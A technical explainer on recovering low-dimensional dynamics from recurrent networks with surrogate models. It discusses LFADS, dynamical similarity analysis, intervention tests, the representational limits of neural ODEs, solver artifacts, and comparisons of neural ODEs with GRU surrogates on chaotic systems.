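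In a phase-coded memory task, the true network stored which of two stimuli it had received in the timing of an oscillation relative to a reference signal. The surrogates were LFADS models, recurrent autoencoders widely used in neuroscience. As their latent dimension increased, reconstruction improved, with rate R² rising from 0.68 to 0.77, but state R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The latent states for the two stimuli separated, as if the network stored them as different levels of activity. Choosing the surrogate with the best reconstruction would therefore have favoured a misleading account of the memory. Its state R² was still 0.92, so a high score on this measure doesn't guarantee the right mechanism either.

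LFADS can also infer inputs, using a controller, while a generator supplies the internal dynamics. Versteeg and colleagues fitted such models to the flip-flop data with different penalties on the inferred inputs. Many of the models had high co-smoothing and cycle consistency but very inaccurate inputs. Models with accurate and inaccurate inputs could have almost identical latent trajectories, both close to the truth, but only those with accurate inputs reproduced the expected fixed points. One model with a weak penalty had no fixed points at the corners of the cube and no unstable fixed points at all. Too strong a penalty caused underfitting, and the researchers needed the true inputs to find a good penalty.

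Supplying the true inputs does not fully solve the problem. In the toolkit's reaching task, a network controls a simulated six-muscle arm and receives feedback about the arm's position. A purely linear surrogate, which had failed on the flip-flop task, appeared to capture the main structure of this network's activity. But the surrogate received the same feedback, which may have supplied much of that structure directly. The same could happen with any agent whose observations reflect its own actions, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence about the agent's internal dynamics.

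Another way to choose a surrogate is to fit several to different samples of data and keep the features they share. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* does this because noise differs between samples while true features do not. This method can remove features that come from noise, but not an error that every fit shares, such as leaving out an input.

### Comparing long-run behaviour

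A good surrogate of a chaotic network will still soon depart from the true trajectory, because small errors grow exponentially. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) therefore also compares properties that don't require the two trajectories to match step by step. One is attractor overlap, D_stsp. Researchers divide the space of observed variables into bins and measure the share of time each system spends in each bin:

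D_stsp = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ is the true system's share of time in bin k and qₖ is the surrogate's. D_stsp is zero if the shares are identical. If a network spends half its time in each of two memory states, but the surrogate spends 90% in one and 10% in the other, D_stsp is about 0.51. Binning quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. *Optimal Recurrent Network Topologies for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) uses 30 bins per variable for three variables, or 27,000 bins in total. With five variables, it uses only 8 per variable but still needs 32,768.

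Spectral distance, D_H, compares how strongly each variable fluctuates at each frequency ω. If F and G are the two normalised power spectra, the distance is

D_H = √(1 − ∫ √(F(ω) G(ω)) dω)

It ranges from 0 for identical spectra to 1 for spectra with no overlap, and researchers average it over the variables.

Even together, these measures can miss basic errors. Suppose a network's state moves clockwise around a circle and the surrogate's moves anticlockwise at the same speed. The two states spend the same time in every bin, and each variable has the same spectrum, so D_stsp and D_H are both zero. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) also points out that both measures describe behaviour after transients have settled. They are therefore poorly suited to intent classifiers and Sokoban agents, which produce their answers while the state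 is still changing.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

Two systems are conjugate if relabelling the states of one produces the other. Formally, if the systems follow the maps f and g, there must be an invertible function φ, continuous in both directions, such that φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)) for every state x. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which attempts to measure how far two systems are from being conjugate.

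The method combines each observed state with several earlier ones into a long vector, reduces these vectors to r coordinates, and fits a linear rule v(t+1) = A v(t). A linear rule can describe nonlinear dynamics if the vectors contain enough information about the state's history. DSA then compares the matrices from the two systems:

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections C, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Researchers often convert the result to an angle, which is 0 for a perfect match.

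Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on systems with known attractors. They trained 240 flip-flop networks with different cell types and activation functions, all with the same arrangement of stable points. DSA gave distances close to zero between the networks, and a classifier could barely identify their architectures from those distances. Distances based on the shape of the trajectories did reveal the architecture.

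Another test compared systems with two stable points, a line attractor or a single stable point. The researchers chose the inputs so that the average trajectories were indistinguishable. DSA still separated the three kinds almost perfectly, because each kind responded differently when noise pushed individual runs off the average path.

DSA also distinguished a change in an attractor's shape from a change in its type. When the researchers smoothly deformed a ring attractor, the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. In a separate experiment, they compared a line attractor with versions progressively closer to a closed ring. The distance stayed near zero until the ring was almost complete, then jumped to nearly π/2.

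Later tests make these results look less decisive. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, compared noisy copies of the same chaotic attractor. As they reduced the noise, the DSA distance changed by 0.017, compared with 0.039 and 0.045 for two measures based on shape. But DSA's distances were also the furthest from zero, even though the attractor was the same. A DSA distance of 0.1 can therefore be interpreted only against a baseline, such as the distance between two sets of runs from the same network.

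Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, object more basically that a valid relabelling of states need not correspond to a rotation. They took a system that moves a fixed fraction of the way toward ½ at each step and rewrote it in warped coordinates. The two versions are conjugate by construction, but the DSA distance, scaled for the number of coordinates, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the warping increased. Their alternative allows only alignments that come from relabelling states, and its distance never exceeded about 0.08. However, they gave it a family of relabellings that included the correct one, which a researcher would not normally know.

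DSA can also match systems whose dynamics differ. For example, suppose one system shifts an endless sequence made from two symbols by one place at each step, and another does the same with three symbols. The first has two fixed points, the sequences that repeat a single symbol, and the second has three, so the systems can't be conjugate. Yet Godara and colleagues show that a generalised rotation perfectly aligns the two systems' ideal, infinite-dimensional linear descriptions. DSA is useful for deciding which of several candidates most resembles a network, but a small distance does not prove that two systems have the same dynamics.

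DSA can also classify two similar systems as different if they receive different inputs. *InputDSA* addresses this by giving separate distances for the internal dynamics and the effect of inputs. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning agents, fitting v(t+1) = A v(t) + B s(t), where s contains the observation, the previous action and the previous reward. In a closed loop, the observations depend partly on earlier hidden states, so separating A from B requires some variation in the observations that the agent did not cause.

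With an artificial network, researchers could compare the rules of motion directly instead of comparing trajectories. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) does this by learning a smooth, invertible change of coordinates that aligns two vector fields. Versteeg and colleagues also consider direct comparison promising but note that it is not straightforward for the GRUs in their toolkit.

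### What only intervention can show

Recorded activity can't show what a direction in state space does if the state never varies independently along it. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) constructs an extreme case with the same three kinds of attractor that Ostrow and colleagues used. The inputs and noise are chosen so that the systems have identical average trajectories and noise correlations. Pushing the state and watching whether it returns, stays or moves to another attractor would distinguish the systems.

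The same approach exposes the invented bit in the two-unit example. In the version where c is slightly visible, flipping c from −0.958 to +0.958 raises the second unit by about 0.57 and leaves the first unchanged. The surrogate predicts that this difference will last until the next pulse. Making the same change in the real network while both units are at −0.958 moves the second unit to about −0.38, but one step later both units are at −0.87, and they then return to −0.958, so the network has no second memory. For the surrogate whose input holds the bit, setting the input to zero in both systems is enough to reveal the mismatch, because the network keeps the bit while the surrogate loses it.

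Intervention can also reveal that a surrogate has left something out. In the earlier linear example, a push on y changed the value stored in x, but a surrogate that kept only x would predict no change.

For an agent, the description should predict behaviour. If a direction is supposed to hold the remembered route through a maze, moving the state along it should change which way the agent turns at a junction. A good surrogate should also predict how far the state must be moved to change the turn and how long the effect lasts. Unlike the injection test in the maze study, these predictions would test the dynamics as well as where the agent stores the route.

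Such a test needs control pushes of the same size in random directions, to show whether the agent is sensitive to any disturbance. The pushed states should stay close to those the agent normally visits, because a surrogate fitted to ordinary runs has no data about distant states. After the push, both the network and the surrogate must run in a closed loop with the environment.

If pushing the hidden state along a direction changes behaviour as predicted, that direction affects behaviour, but the description may still be incomplete. To test whether it is complete, researchers can preserve the values of the variables in the description, randomise the rest of the hidden state, and check whether the agent still behaves as predicted. They can do this in an artificial network because they can set every entry of the hidden state, but rarely in a brain, where they record only some of the neurons.

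## What is a neural-ODE surrogate, and what can it not represent?

A neural-ODE surrogate describes a network's activity as a point moving continuously through a space of a few dimensions. A small neural network gives the point's direction and speed at every position. If the surrogate is accurate, researchers can plot this vector field, find its fixed points, where the speed is zero, and calculate their stability. However, the network under study usually updates its state in discrete steps, following a map, and no continuous flow in the same space can reproduce some maps.

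### Building the surrogate

Suppose the data are the inputs u(0), u(1), … and hidden states h(0), h(1), …, h(T) of a trained network. The surrogate has a d-dimensional latent state z, and an encoder computes its initial value, z(0). With an artificial network, h(0) is available, so the encoder can be a simple function of it. Chen and colleagues designed their encoder for time series whose starting state is unknown, using a recurrent network that reads the whole sequence backwards and returns a probability distribution over z(0). This kind of encoder can store information about later inputs in z(0), although the network under study had not yet received them at time 0.

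The vector field is typically a network with one hidden layer:

dz/dt = f(z, u) = A tanh(Bz + Eu + b) + c

Known inputs u(t) enter through the matrix E. The surrogate holds u(t) constant from step t to step t+1 because the recurrent network uses one input per step. Interpolating between u(t) and u(t+1) would let the next input affect the latent state too early.

A numerical solver then follows the vector field from z(0) to z(1), z(2) and so on. Euler's method evaluates f once per solver step, while the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, RK4, evaluates it four times and takes a weighted average of the results. Halving the step length roughly halves Euler's accumulated error but divides RK4's by about 16. A readout such as ĥ(t) = Cz(t) + k converts the latent state into predicted activity, and training minimises the average of |h(t) − ĥ(t)|² over all steps and runs.

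There are two main ways to compute the gradients. Backpropagation through the solver stores every intermediate state and applies the chain rule to each operation in reverse. The adjoint method, which Chen and colleagues adapted for neural ODEs, instead solves a second differential equation backwards in time. Its variable is the adjoint, a(t) = ∂L/∂z(t), which measures how much the loss L would change if the latent state at time t changed slightly. Between data points it follows

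da/dt = −(∂f/∂z)ᵀ a

and at each data point it jumps by the derivative of the error there. The gradient for the weights θ is the integral of (∂f/∂θ)ᵀa over the run. The method recomputes z backwards as it goes, so its memory use does not grow with the number of solver steps. Early versions of the paper reported that the backward pass needed only about half as many evaluations of f as the forward pass. Chen and colleagues have since corrected the ratio to about 0.8, after Vanni and colleagues traced the old figure to a logging bug in 2026.

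Recomputing z backwards amplifies rounding errors in directions that contract in forward time, because those directions expand in backward time. If a displacement shrinks to 8% of its size over some interval, a rounding error grows about twelvefold over the same interval in reverse. A surrogate with three latent variables needs little memory anyway, so backpropagating through the solver is often simpler.

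A neural ODE can reach a low loss without learning the right vector field. Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, trained a neural ODE to predict which of three valleys a particle would come to rest in. The true vector field has a stable point in each valley. The trained one had none and instead pushed the three classes into different regions, because the loss depended only on the final classification. Matching the state at every step is a much stronger constraint, but even perfect knowledge of the trajectories determines the vector field only at the states they visit, as Farenga and Manzoni (2026) show in *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*.

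### Capacity without extra dimensions

The number of units in a GRU determines the dimension of its state and the complexity of its update rule. Without inputs, a GRU with d units has three d-by-d weight matrices and three bias vectors, or 3d² + 3d parameters. A GRU with three units therefore has 27 + 9 = 36 parameters.

A neural ODE can have more parameters without having more latent variables. With d latent variables and m hidden units, f has md weights in B, m offsets in b, dm weights in A and d offsets in c. For d = 3 and m = 128, that is 384 + 128 + 384 + 3 = 899 parameters. A GRU would need 17 units to have at least as many, and its state would then have 17 dimensions, which would allow more invented variables.

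With enough hidden units, a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous vector field on a bounded region as closely as desired. *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that this remains true if the approximation must have exact fixed points at chosen positions. For a given hidden layer, each required fixed point sets a linear equation for the output weights, and training can adjust the remaining free parameters. In a model of competing species with four equilibria, the constrained network's test error was up to about five times lower than that of an unconstrained network with the same architecture.

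A researcher who has already found a network's fixed points could use this method to build them into the surrogate. They would need to know the points' latent positions in advance, for instance from a fixed PCA projection. The method does not constrain the Jacobian, so a point that is stable in the network could be unstable in the surrogate.

### What one or two GRU units can do

Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated Recurrent Units Viewed Through the Lens of Continuous Time Dynamical Systems*, studied what GRUs can represent in very few dimensions. They treated the GRU's update as an Euler step of the flow

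dh/dt = (1 − s) ⊙ (tanh(U(r ⊙ h) + b) − h)

where s and r are the values of the update and reset gates, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Since 1 − s is always positive, the update gate changes how fast each unit moves but not where the fixed points are. The researchers therefore left it out of most of their analysis. This is safe for the positions of fixed points, although with two or more units, unequal speeds can change their stability.

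One unit allows only three arrangements of fixed points: a single stable point, a stable point with another that attracts from one side only, or two stable points separated by an unstable one. It can therefore store one bit but cannot oscillate. Jordan and colleagues found two-unit systems with up to 11 fixed points, five of them stable, and also found stable limit cycles.

An exploration of the parameters of two-unit GRUs found no ring attractor or exact line attractor, though this does not prove that two units cannot produce them. The closest result to a line attractor was a short stretch along which the state moved very slowly. Training gave similar results when two-unit GRUs with a linear readout had to predict 29 steps of a trajectory from one starting observation. The trained networks learned the limit cycle of a simple neuron model and approximated a line attractor over a short interval,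 but they replaced a ring attractor with a few separate fixed points. The fit to the ring improved with 4, 8 and 16 units.

The ring attractor used in this test has a simple vector field in two dimensions:

dx/dt = −(x² + y² − 1)x
dy/dt = −(x² + y² − 1)y

A two-dimensional neural ODE can approximate this field as closely as desired if it has enough hidden units, whereas the GRU needed more dimensions. Small errors in the neural ODE would still cause slow drift around the ring.

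### Steps that no flow can take

Suppose a network multiplies a stored number by −0.9 at every step, so that 1 becomes −0.9, then 0.81, then −0.729. No one-dimensional ODE can do this. After one step, a state that starts at 0 must be back at 0, and a state that starts at 1 must be at −0.9. The second trajectory starts above the first and ends below it, so the two would have to meet, but different trajectories of a flow cannot meet. Kuehn and Kuntz (2023), in *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs*, use this argument for the map from x to −x.

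They also prove a more general limit, which applies in any number of dimensions and even if the vector field changes with time. Let M be the matrix of derivatives of the state after one step with respect to the state before it. For a smooth flow,

det M = exp(∫ tr(∂f/∂z) dt)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and the integral runs along the trajectory. An exponential is always positive, so the step is invertible and preserves orientation, meaning that it never turns a shape into its mirror image. Multiplication by −0.9 has a determinant of −0.9 and is therefore impossible in one dimension.

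This gives a simple check before fitting. If the directions that a surrogate should describe include an odd number of negative eigenvalues at a fixed point of the network, a flow with the same number of dimensions cannot reproduce them. An even number is not always enough. For example, under constant input, a two-dimensional flow cannot produce eigenvalues of −0.9 and −0.5, even though their product is positive. Such a flow can produce negative eigenvalues only by rotating half a turn per step, which makes the two eigenvalues equal.

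Two dimensions are enough for −0.9 alone, if the state rotates while it shrinks:

dx/dt = −0.105x − πy
dy/dt = πx − 0.105y

After one step, (x, y) becomes (−0.9x, −0.9y). If y starts at 0, then at every whole step y returns to 0 and x matches the network exactly. However, the surrogate now has a second variable with its own memory. Perturbing y would make the surrogate predict a slowly decaying disturbance that alternates in sign and has no counterpart in the network.

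Flows also cannot merge states; they can only bring them closer together. Suppose a cue makes the network clear its one-bit memory by moving both −0.958 and +0.958 to exactly 0 in a single step. A flow with dz/dt = −7z during the cue, for example, shrinks +0.958 to about 0.0009. This is close enough for many purposes, but 0 is an unstable fixed point of the memory. If the surrogate then follows the usual rule h → tanh(2h) at whole steps, the remainder grows to about 0.68 within ten steps, and the surrogate recovers the bit that the network cleared.

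Merging matters only if it affects the states the surrogate has to describe. In the earlier example, the network's hundred units all become equal after one step, so many states merge in that step. A one-dimensional surrogate fitted to the shared value from then on does not have to reproduce that merging.

The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), is chaotic with one variable. It stretches the interval from 0 to 1 and folds it back onto itself, so that 0.2 and 0.8 both land on 0.64. An autonomous flow on a line cannot fold the line in this way, and the state can only move in one direction, towards a fixed point or out of the region. Trajectories in a plane cannot cross either, which also rules out chaos. As Jordan and colleagues note, a continuous-time system needs at least three dimensions to be chaotic. A two-dimensional neural ODE fitted to a chaotic network will therefore always get the long-run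 behaviour wrong, however many hidden units the ODE has.

### What extra dimensions can repair

In *Augmented Neural ODEs*, Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) trained an ordinary neural ODE to map −1 to 1 and 1 to −1. The trained model mapped every input to 0, which minimises the squared error if trajectories cannot cross. They proposed adding variables that start at zero, so that trajectories can pass around each other.

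In another task, a neural ODE followed by a linear readout had to separate a central region from a ring around it, which would require the central points to pass through the ring. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives a simpler example with three points on a line, where −1 and ½ cannot be separated from 0 because a flow preserves the order of the points.

In the plane, the ordinary neural ODE eventually learned a good approximation, because the training data were separate points and the flow could squeeze the central points through the gaps between the others. The resulting vector field was contorted, and the model generalised poorly to slices of the input space left out of training. The augmented neural ODE lifted the central points into the added dimension and had almost no error on the missing slices. In the one-dimensional version of the task, the number of vector-field evaluations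 the solver needed nearly doubled during training for the ordinary model but hardly changed for the augmented one.

A surrogate with too few dimensions could fail in the same way. It might reproduce all the recorded trajectories with a contorted vector field, and any fixed points between those trajectories would then be weak evidence about the recurrent network's own fixed points. A sharp rise in solver evaluations during training is a useful warning sign of this problem.

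Kuehn and Kuntz describe the suspension flow, a construction that turns any smooth invertible map in n dimensions into a flow in n + 1. The extra coordinate acts as a clock, and the other coordinates stay fixed while it runs from the start of a step to the end. The end of each step is glued to the start of the next so that crossing the join applies the map. The glued space may not fit into ordinary (n + 1)-dimensional space, and their version for ordinary space uses 2n + 2 dimensions and two additional, possibly nonlinear, layers.

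This construction is exact at whole steps, but the clock never stops, so the flow has no fixed points. Each fixed point of the original map becomes a closed loop that takes one step to complete. A surrogate with added dimensions could therefore predict the activity perfectly and still have none of the fixed points the researcher wanted to find.

Maps with folds, which send different points to the same point, are even harder to represent. If the added variables must return to zero after each step, a neural ODE cannot represent the logistic map, however many variables are added. The values 0.2 and 0.8 both map to 0.64, so two trajectories that start at different points, with the added variables at zero, would have to meet, which ODE trajectories cannot do. Kuehn and Kuntz prove that the same is true of a broad class of maps with folds.

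If the added variables can end anywhere, a neural ODE with linear layers before and after it can represent any continuous function. For a function Ψ of one number, two dimensions are enough:

dx/dt = 0
dy/dt = Ψ(x)

Starting from (x, 0), the state after one unit of time is (x, Ψ(x)), and the readout returns the second coordinate, y. This matches repeated application of Ψ only for the first step. With Ψ(x) = 4x(1 − x) and x = 0.2, y is 0.64 after one step and 1.28 after two, whereas the logistic map gives 0.64 and then about 0.92. Such universality results cover a single pass from input to output, but a surrogate must follow the network for many steps.

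Each added dimension also increases the risk that the surrogate can have features the recurrent network lacks. So it makes sense to add a dimension for an identified reason, such as a negative eigenvalue, and then intervene on the new variable to test what it does.

### The solver is part of the model

A neural ODE's output depends on the solver's step size as well as the vector field, because Euler steps that are too long can make a stable fixed point unstable. If f(z) = −25z and the step is 0.1, each Euler step multiplies the state by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the state moves away from the fixed point at 0. The true flow multiplies it by e^(−2.5), or about 0.08, over the same interval.

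The same discrepancy affects training, which adjusts the vector field until the computed trajectories match the data. With Euler steps of length 1, the field f(z) = −1.9z multiplies the state by −0.9 at each step, so it can fit data that no one-dimensional flow can produce. An accurate solver would multiply the state by e^(−1.9), or about 0.15, without changing its sign. Dupont and colleagues point out that residual networks, whose layers have the form of Euler steps, escape the limits of flows in this way, because discrete jumps let trajectories cross. A surrogate trained like this is a discrete map, and its stability should be judged from the multiplier −0.9 rather than e^(−1.9).

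Lu and Tsai (2025), in *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, derive the general rule for linear systems. If the true eigenvalue is λ and the solver's step is Δ, the fitted eigenvalue λ̂ satisfies

p(λ̂Δ) = e^(λΔ)

where p is the solver's multiplier for one step. For Euler's method, p(x) = 1 + x. The table applies this rule to a state that rotates by half a radian per step and neither grows nor shrinks. Two of the solvers are implicit, which means that they have to solve an equation at every step. Implicit Euler uses the vector field at the end of the step, and the implicit midpoint rule uses it halfway between the start and the end.

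| Solver used in training | Fitted growth rate per step | Behaviour of the fitted flow |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | −0.122 | spirals inward |
| Implicit Euler | +0.122 | spirals outward |
| RK4 | +0.0001 | spirals outward very slowly |
| Implicit midpoint | 0 | keeps circling |

All four fit the data perfectly, but eigenvalues computed from the fitted fields would classify the fixed point as stable, unstable or neutral, depending on the solver.

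In one example, Lu and Tsai trained a neural network on data from a damped pendulum, using RK4 as the solver. The model fitted the data points well, but when they solved the learned equation accurately, the swings grew. They warn that a smaller step or a higher-order explicit method does not generally remove the problem, and recommend the implicit midpoint rule. The RK4 error in the table would take nearly 10,000 steps to increase a displacement by a factor of e. That is harmless in a task of 100 steps, but the error could still give the wrong sign for the slow eigenvalue of a line or ring attractor.

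For nonlinear systems, *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) describes what training recovers as a perturbed version of the true equation. For Euler's method, expanding the solution in powers of Δ gives

fitted field = f + (Δ/2)(∂f/∂z) f + …

At a fixed point f is zero, so the correction disappears and the point stays in the right place. The Jacobian there becomes J + (Δ/2)J² + …, so the stability can be wrong, and checking only the positions of fixed points would miss this error.

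In *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022) propose testing for the problem by solving the trained model again with progressively smaller steps and checking whether it still matches the true trajectory. They used Euler and RK4 solvers to train linear models on a frictionless oscillator, sampled every 0.1 units of time. The Euler-trained model was accurate only when its solver used steps of 0.1. Lu and Tsai's rule explains the failure, since the fitted field has a spurious decay rate of about 0.05, which would make an accurate solution lose about 63% of its amplitude in 20 units of time. The RK4-trained model's error levelled off at a low value as the steps shrank.

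The two solvers gave the same contrast on a nonlinear pendulum, a predator–prey model, a stiff version of the pendulum and a simulated fluid. Krishnapriyan and colleagues left out chaotic and extremely stiff systems. Passing the test shows that a model behaves as a flow, but not that the flow is correct.

Ott and colleagues found the same dependence in classifiers, including ones for images. Accuracy did not clearly depend on the step length if training and testing used the same solver. But after training with large steps, accuracy dropped sharply when they switched to a more accurate solver. The choice of solver no longer mattered below a critical step length, which differed between datasets and was larger for RK4 than for Euler's method. They propose testing the model with a more accurate solver every 50 training iterations and shortening the step if accuracy drops.

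Training on long runs can make the solver's influence stronger. Farenga and Manzoni consider a stable linear system whose trajectories decay to zero. As the runs get longer, the average error tends to zero for any fitted eigenvalue whose computed trajectory also decays, whether or not the eigenvalue is right. The loss is then nearly the same for all eigenvalues that are stable under the solver. In their example, the true eigenvalue is −20 + 2i and the Euler step is 0.2. Euler's method diverges with that eigenvalue, and Lu and Tsai's rule gives a best fit of about −4.9 + 0.04i. A surrogate that remains stable after such training may be stable because of the solver.

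Their alternative, velocity matching, uses no solver during training. It draws a straight line between each pair of successive states, picks random points on the line, and trains f to match the line's slope at those points. On simulated physical systems, after the same number of training iterations, its errors were less than a tenth of those of methods that fit trajectories. The trained models also worked with solvers and step sizes other than those used to train the competing methods.

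These systems were continuous, so a straight line between closely spaced samples was a good approximation to the real path. A recurrent network can jump a long way in one step, and the line then passes through states the network never occupies. If the network multiplies its state by −0.9, velocity matching fits a rate of about −0.31, which gives a multiplier of +0.73 instead of −0.9. This error is obvious at the first step, whereas the Euler-trained model's error is not.

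### What happens between steps

A neural-ODE surrogate has a state at every moment, including the times between a discrete-time recurrent network's steps. The network has no states at those times, so the data do not determine what the surrogate's should be. For example, if the network's state makes a quarter turn anticlockwise at each step, the surrogate can match it by making a quarter turn anticlockwise, one and a quarter turns anticlockwise, or three quarters of a turn clockwise. The four-step cycle in the Lunar Lander agent has this ambiguity.

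Adding 2πi per step to a continuous-time eigenvalue adds a full turn between samples but leaves the discrete-time multiplier unchanged. Lu and Tsai exclude these extra turns by assuming that the true system rotates by less than half a turn between samples, which is known as the Nyquist condition. Researchers can meet this condition for a pendulum by sampling more often, but a discrete-step network has no states between steps to sample, so choosing the slowest rotation is only a convention. When the rotation is exactly half a turn per step, as in the two-dimensional flow for −0.9, this convention doesn't determine its direction.

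The ambiguity also affects fixed points. Every fixed point of the vector field is a fixed point of the one-step map, but the reverse is not true. If a flow rotates the plane by one full turn per step, every state returns to its starting place, but the field is zero only at the centre. Searching for zeros of the field would find only that one point, even though every state in the plane is a fixed point of the network. It is safer to compare them by running the surrogate for one full step and searching for states that end where they started, using the same score q as for the network.

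Speeds, directions and curves between whole steps are therefore properties of the surrogate. They have a physical meaning if the network is a finely stepped approximation to a differential equation, as many models of brain circuits are. In a GRU or LSTM policy, a smooth path is a reasonable summary of the motion if the distance the hidden state typically moves in one step is small compared with the overall spread of its states. If that distance is large, only the surrogate's predictions at whole steps can be checked against the network.

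## Do neural ODEs recover low-dimensional dynamics better than standard recurrent cells?

On simulated brain recordings with known dynamics, neural ODEs have recovered those dynamics more accurately than GRUs, and with fewer latent variables. Most of this advantage comes from two features of the update rule that a discrete-time network can also have, and little of it comes from continuous time.

Nearly all direct comparisons come from neuroscience, where the surrogate has to reproduce spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons emit. It predicts a firing rate for each neuron in each time bin, and training maximizes the probability it assigns to the observed spike counts.

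### Early signs

Early results suggested that GRUs need many dimensions to describe simple systems. *Variational Online Learning of Neural Dynamics* fitted LFADS, whose dynamics come from a GRU, to simulated spikes from a two-dimensional oscillating system. The log-likelihood per time bin was −0.1274 with 2 GRU units, −0.1272 with 20 and −0.1193 with 50. The paper's own method did better, reaching −0.1142 with only two dimensions.

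*Inferring Latent Dynamics Underlying Neural Population Activity via Neural Differential Equations* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2021) introduced PLNDE, a neural ODE adapted to spikes. PLNDE accurately recovered the fixed points and the overall pattern of motion in several simulated systems, including the FitzHugh–Nagumo neuron model and a model of decision-making with attractors. It also inferred firing rates and latent trajectories better than existing methods, especially when trials and spikes were few. But it remained unclear how a neural ODE would compare with a recurrent cell in an otherwise identical model, and which of its features accounted for the difference.

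### A direct comparison on chaotic systems

Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, addressed both questions. Their main test case was the Arneodo system, a mildly chaotic system based on a model of an ecosystem:

dx/dt = y
dy/dt = z
dz/dt = 5.5x − 4.5y − z − x³

They simulated a long trajectory and converted it into the firing rates of ten neurons, each of which depended on a random weighted sum of x, y and z. They randomly sampled spikes from these rates, which gave about 1.6 per neuron per bin. They then cut the recording into 1,600 segments of 70 bins and reserved 320 for validation.

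All the surrogates had the same encoder and the same type of readout. The encoder read a whole segment of spikes and set the initial latent state, from which the dynamics had to generate the entire segment without further information. Some surrogates used a GRU for the dynamics, and others used a neural ODE with one hidden layer of 128 tanh units. The researchers trained five random initialisations at each latent size.

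The GRU needed ten latent dimensions to match the three-dimensional neural ODE's accuracy in reconstructing the activity. With ten units, it still had only 330 parameters, compared with 899 in the neural ODE's vector field.

Even large GRUs did not recover the true latent state well. State R² measures the share of variance in a model's latent state that a linear function of the true state explains. The best GRU, which had 50 units, scored 0.69, while the three-dimensional neural ODE scored 0.94. Neural ODEs with more dimensions scored gradually lower as their latent states began to include features absent from the true system. The two-dimensional neural ODE also scored poorly, as expected, because a flow in a plane cannot be chaotic.

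State R² probably underrates the GRU somewhat. Each step of a GRU does little more than squash weighted sums, so to approximate a term such as x³ it may have to hold intermediate results in units that are part of its state. The neural ODE computes such results in its 128 hidden units, which do not count as latent variables. A GRU unit that holds x³ depends only on the true state, but a linear function of x, y and z cannot fully predict it. Even so, a researcher would still have to make sense of a 50-dimensional state.

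The results were similar for the Rössler and Lorenz systems, two other chaotic systems with three variables. The neural ODE again had its highest state R² at three dimensions. The GRU's state R² rose with size and then levelled off, and on the Lorenz system it began to fall above 100 units.

Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath also simulated recordings of 100 neurons from the Arneodo system and two ten-dimensional systems, Mac Arthur and Mackey–Glass. The Mac Arthur system describes five species competing for five resources. The Mackey–Glass system has a single variable with delayed feedback, which they made ten-dimensional by stacking its values at ten successive delays. The neural ODE again needed fewer dimensions and inferred more accurate trajectories. However, the "true" dimension of the Mackey–Glass system is partly a convention, because the rate of change of the oldest stacked value depends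 on a still older value outside the stack.

### Eigenvalues at the fixed points

The Arneodo system has three fixed points, at x = 0 and x ≈ ±2.35, with y and z equal to zero. Its equations give the following rates per unit of time:

| Fixed point | One direction | Remaining two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | grows at 0.89 | rotate and shrink at 0.94 |
| Either outer point | shrinks at 1.83 | rotate and grow at 0.41 |

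Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath searched for fixed points from 1,024 states on each surrogate's trajectories and compared the eigenvalues at those points with the true ones, expressed as multipliers per bin. The three-dimensional neural ODEs matched the true fixed points and their stability well overall. The three-dimensional GRUs did not adequately recover them for any of the three systems.

Larger GRUs, with 10 units for the Arneodo system and 25 for the other two, reconstructed the activity well, but their fixed points had many extra directions along which displacements shrank. A GRU could therefore start a segment far from the region it normally visited and then move into that region, which left long tails on plots of its trajectories. Ten-dimensional neural ODEs usually captured the main eigenvalues but added decaying oscillations that the true system did not have.

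If a larger state space contains a three-dimensional system and nearby states return to it, the additional directions must shrink, so extra shrinking directions are not necessarily a mistake. However, the tails look like part of the dynamics. They occur at the start of a segment, so recomputing state R² without the first few bins would show how much of the GRU's shortfall they explain.

### Why the neural ODE did better

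The neural ODE differed from the GRU in four ways. It used a numerical solver, computed its update with a larger network, and added that update to the previous state through a skip connection. It also learned incrementally, starting with the first five bins of each segment and adding five more every 150 epochs.

To separate these effects, the researchers first replaced the solver with a single step per time bin:

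h(t) = h(t−1) + Δ·W₂ tanh(W₁h(t−1) + b₁) + b₂, with Δ = 0.1

The model essentially takes one Euler step per bin, so it is a discrete map and, in effect, a kind of recurrent cell. It performed as well as the neural ODE, so continuous time was not critical. The researchers then removed the other features one at a time, using the Arneodo data.

| Version | How it computes the next state | Effect on reconstruction |
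|---|---|---|
| Discretised neural ODE | previous state plus the output of a two-layer network | baseline |
| Without incremental training | the same | slightly worse |
| Without the larger network | previous state plus the output of a single tanh layer | much worse |
| Without the skip connection | output of a two-layer network alone | much worse, to a similar degree |

The effect of the two-layer network is unsurprising, since with three latent variables it has 899 parameters and a single tanh layer has 12.

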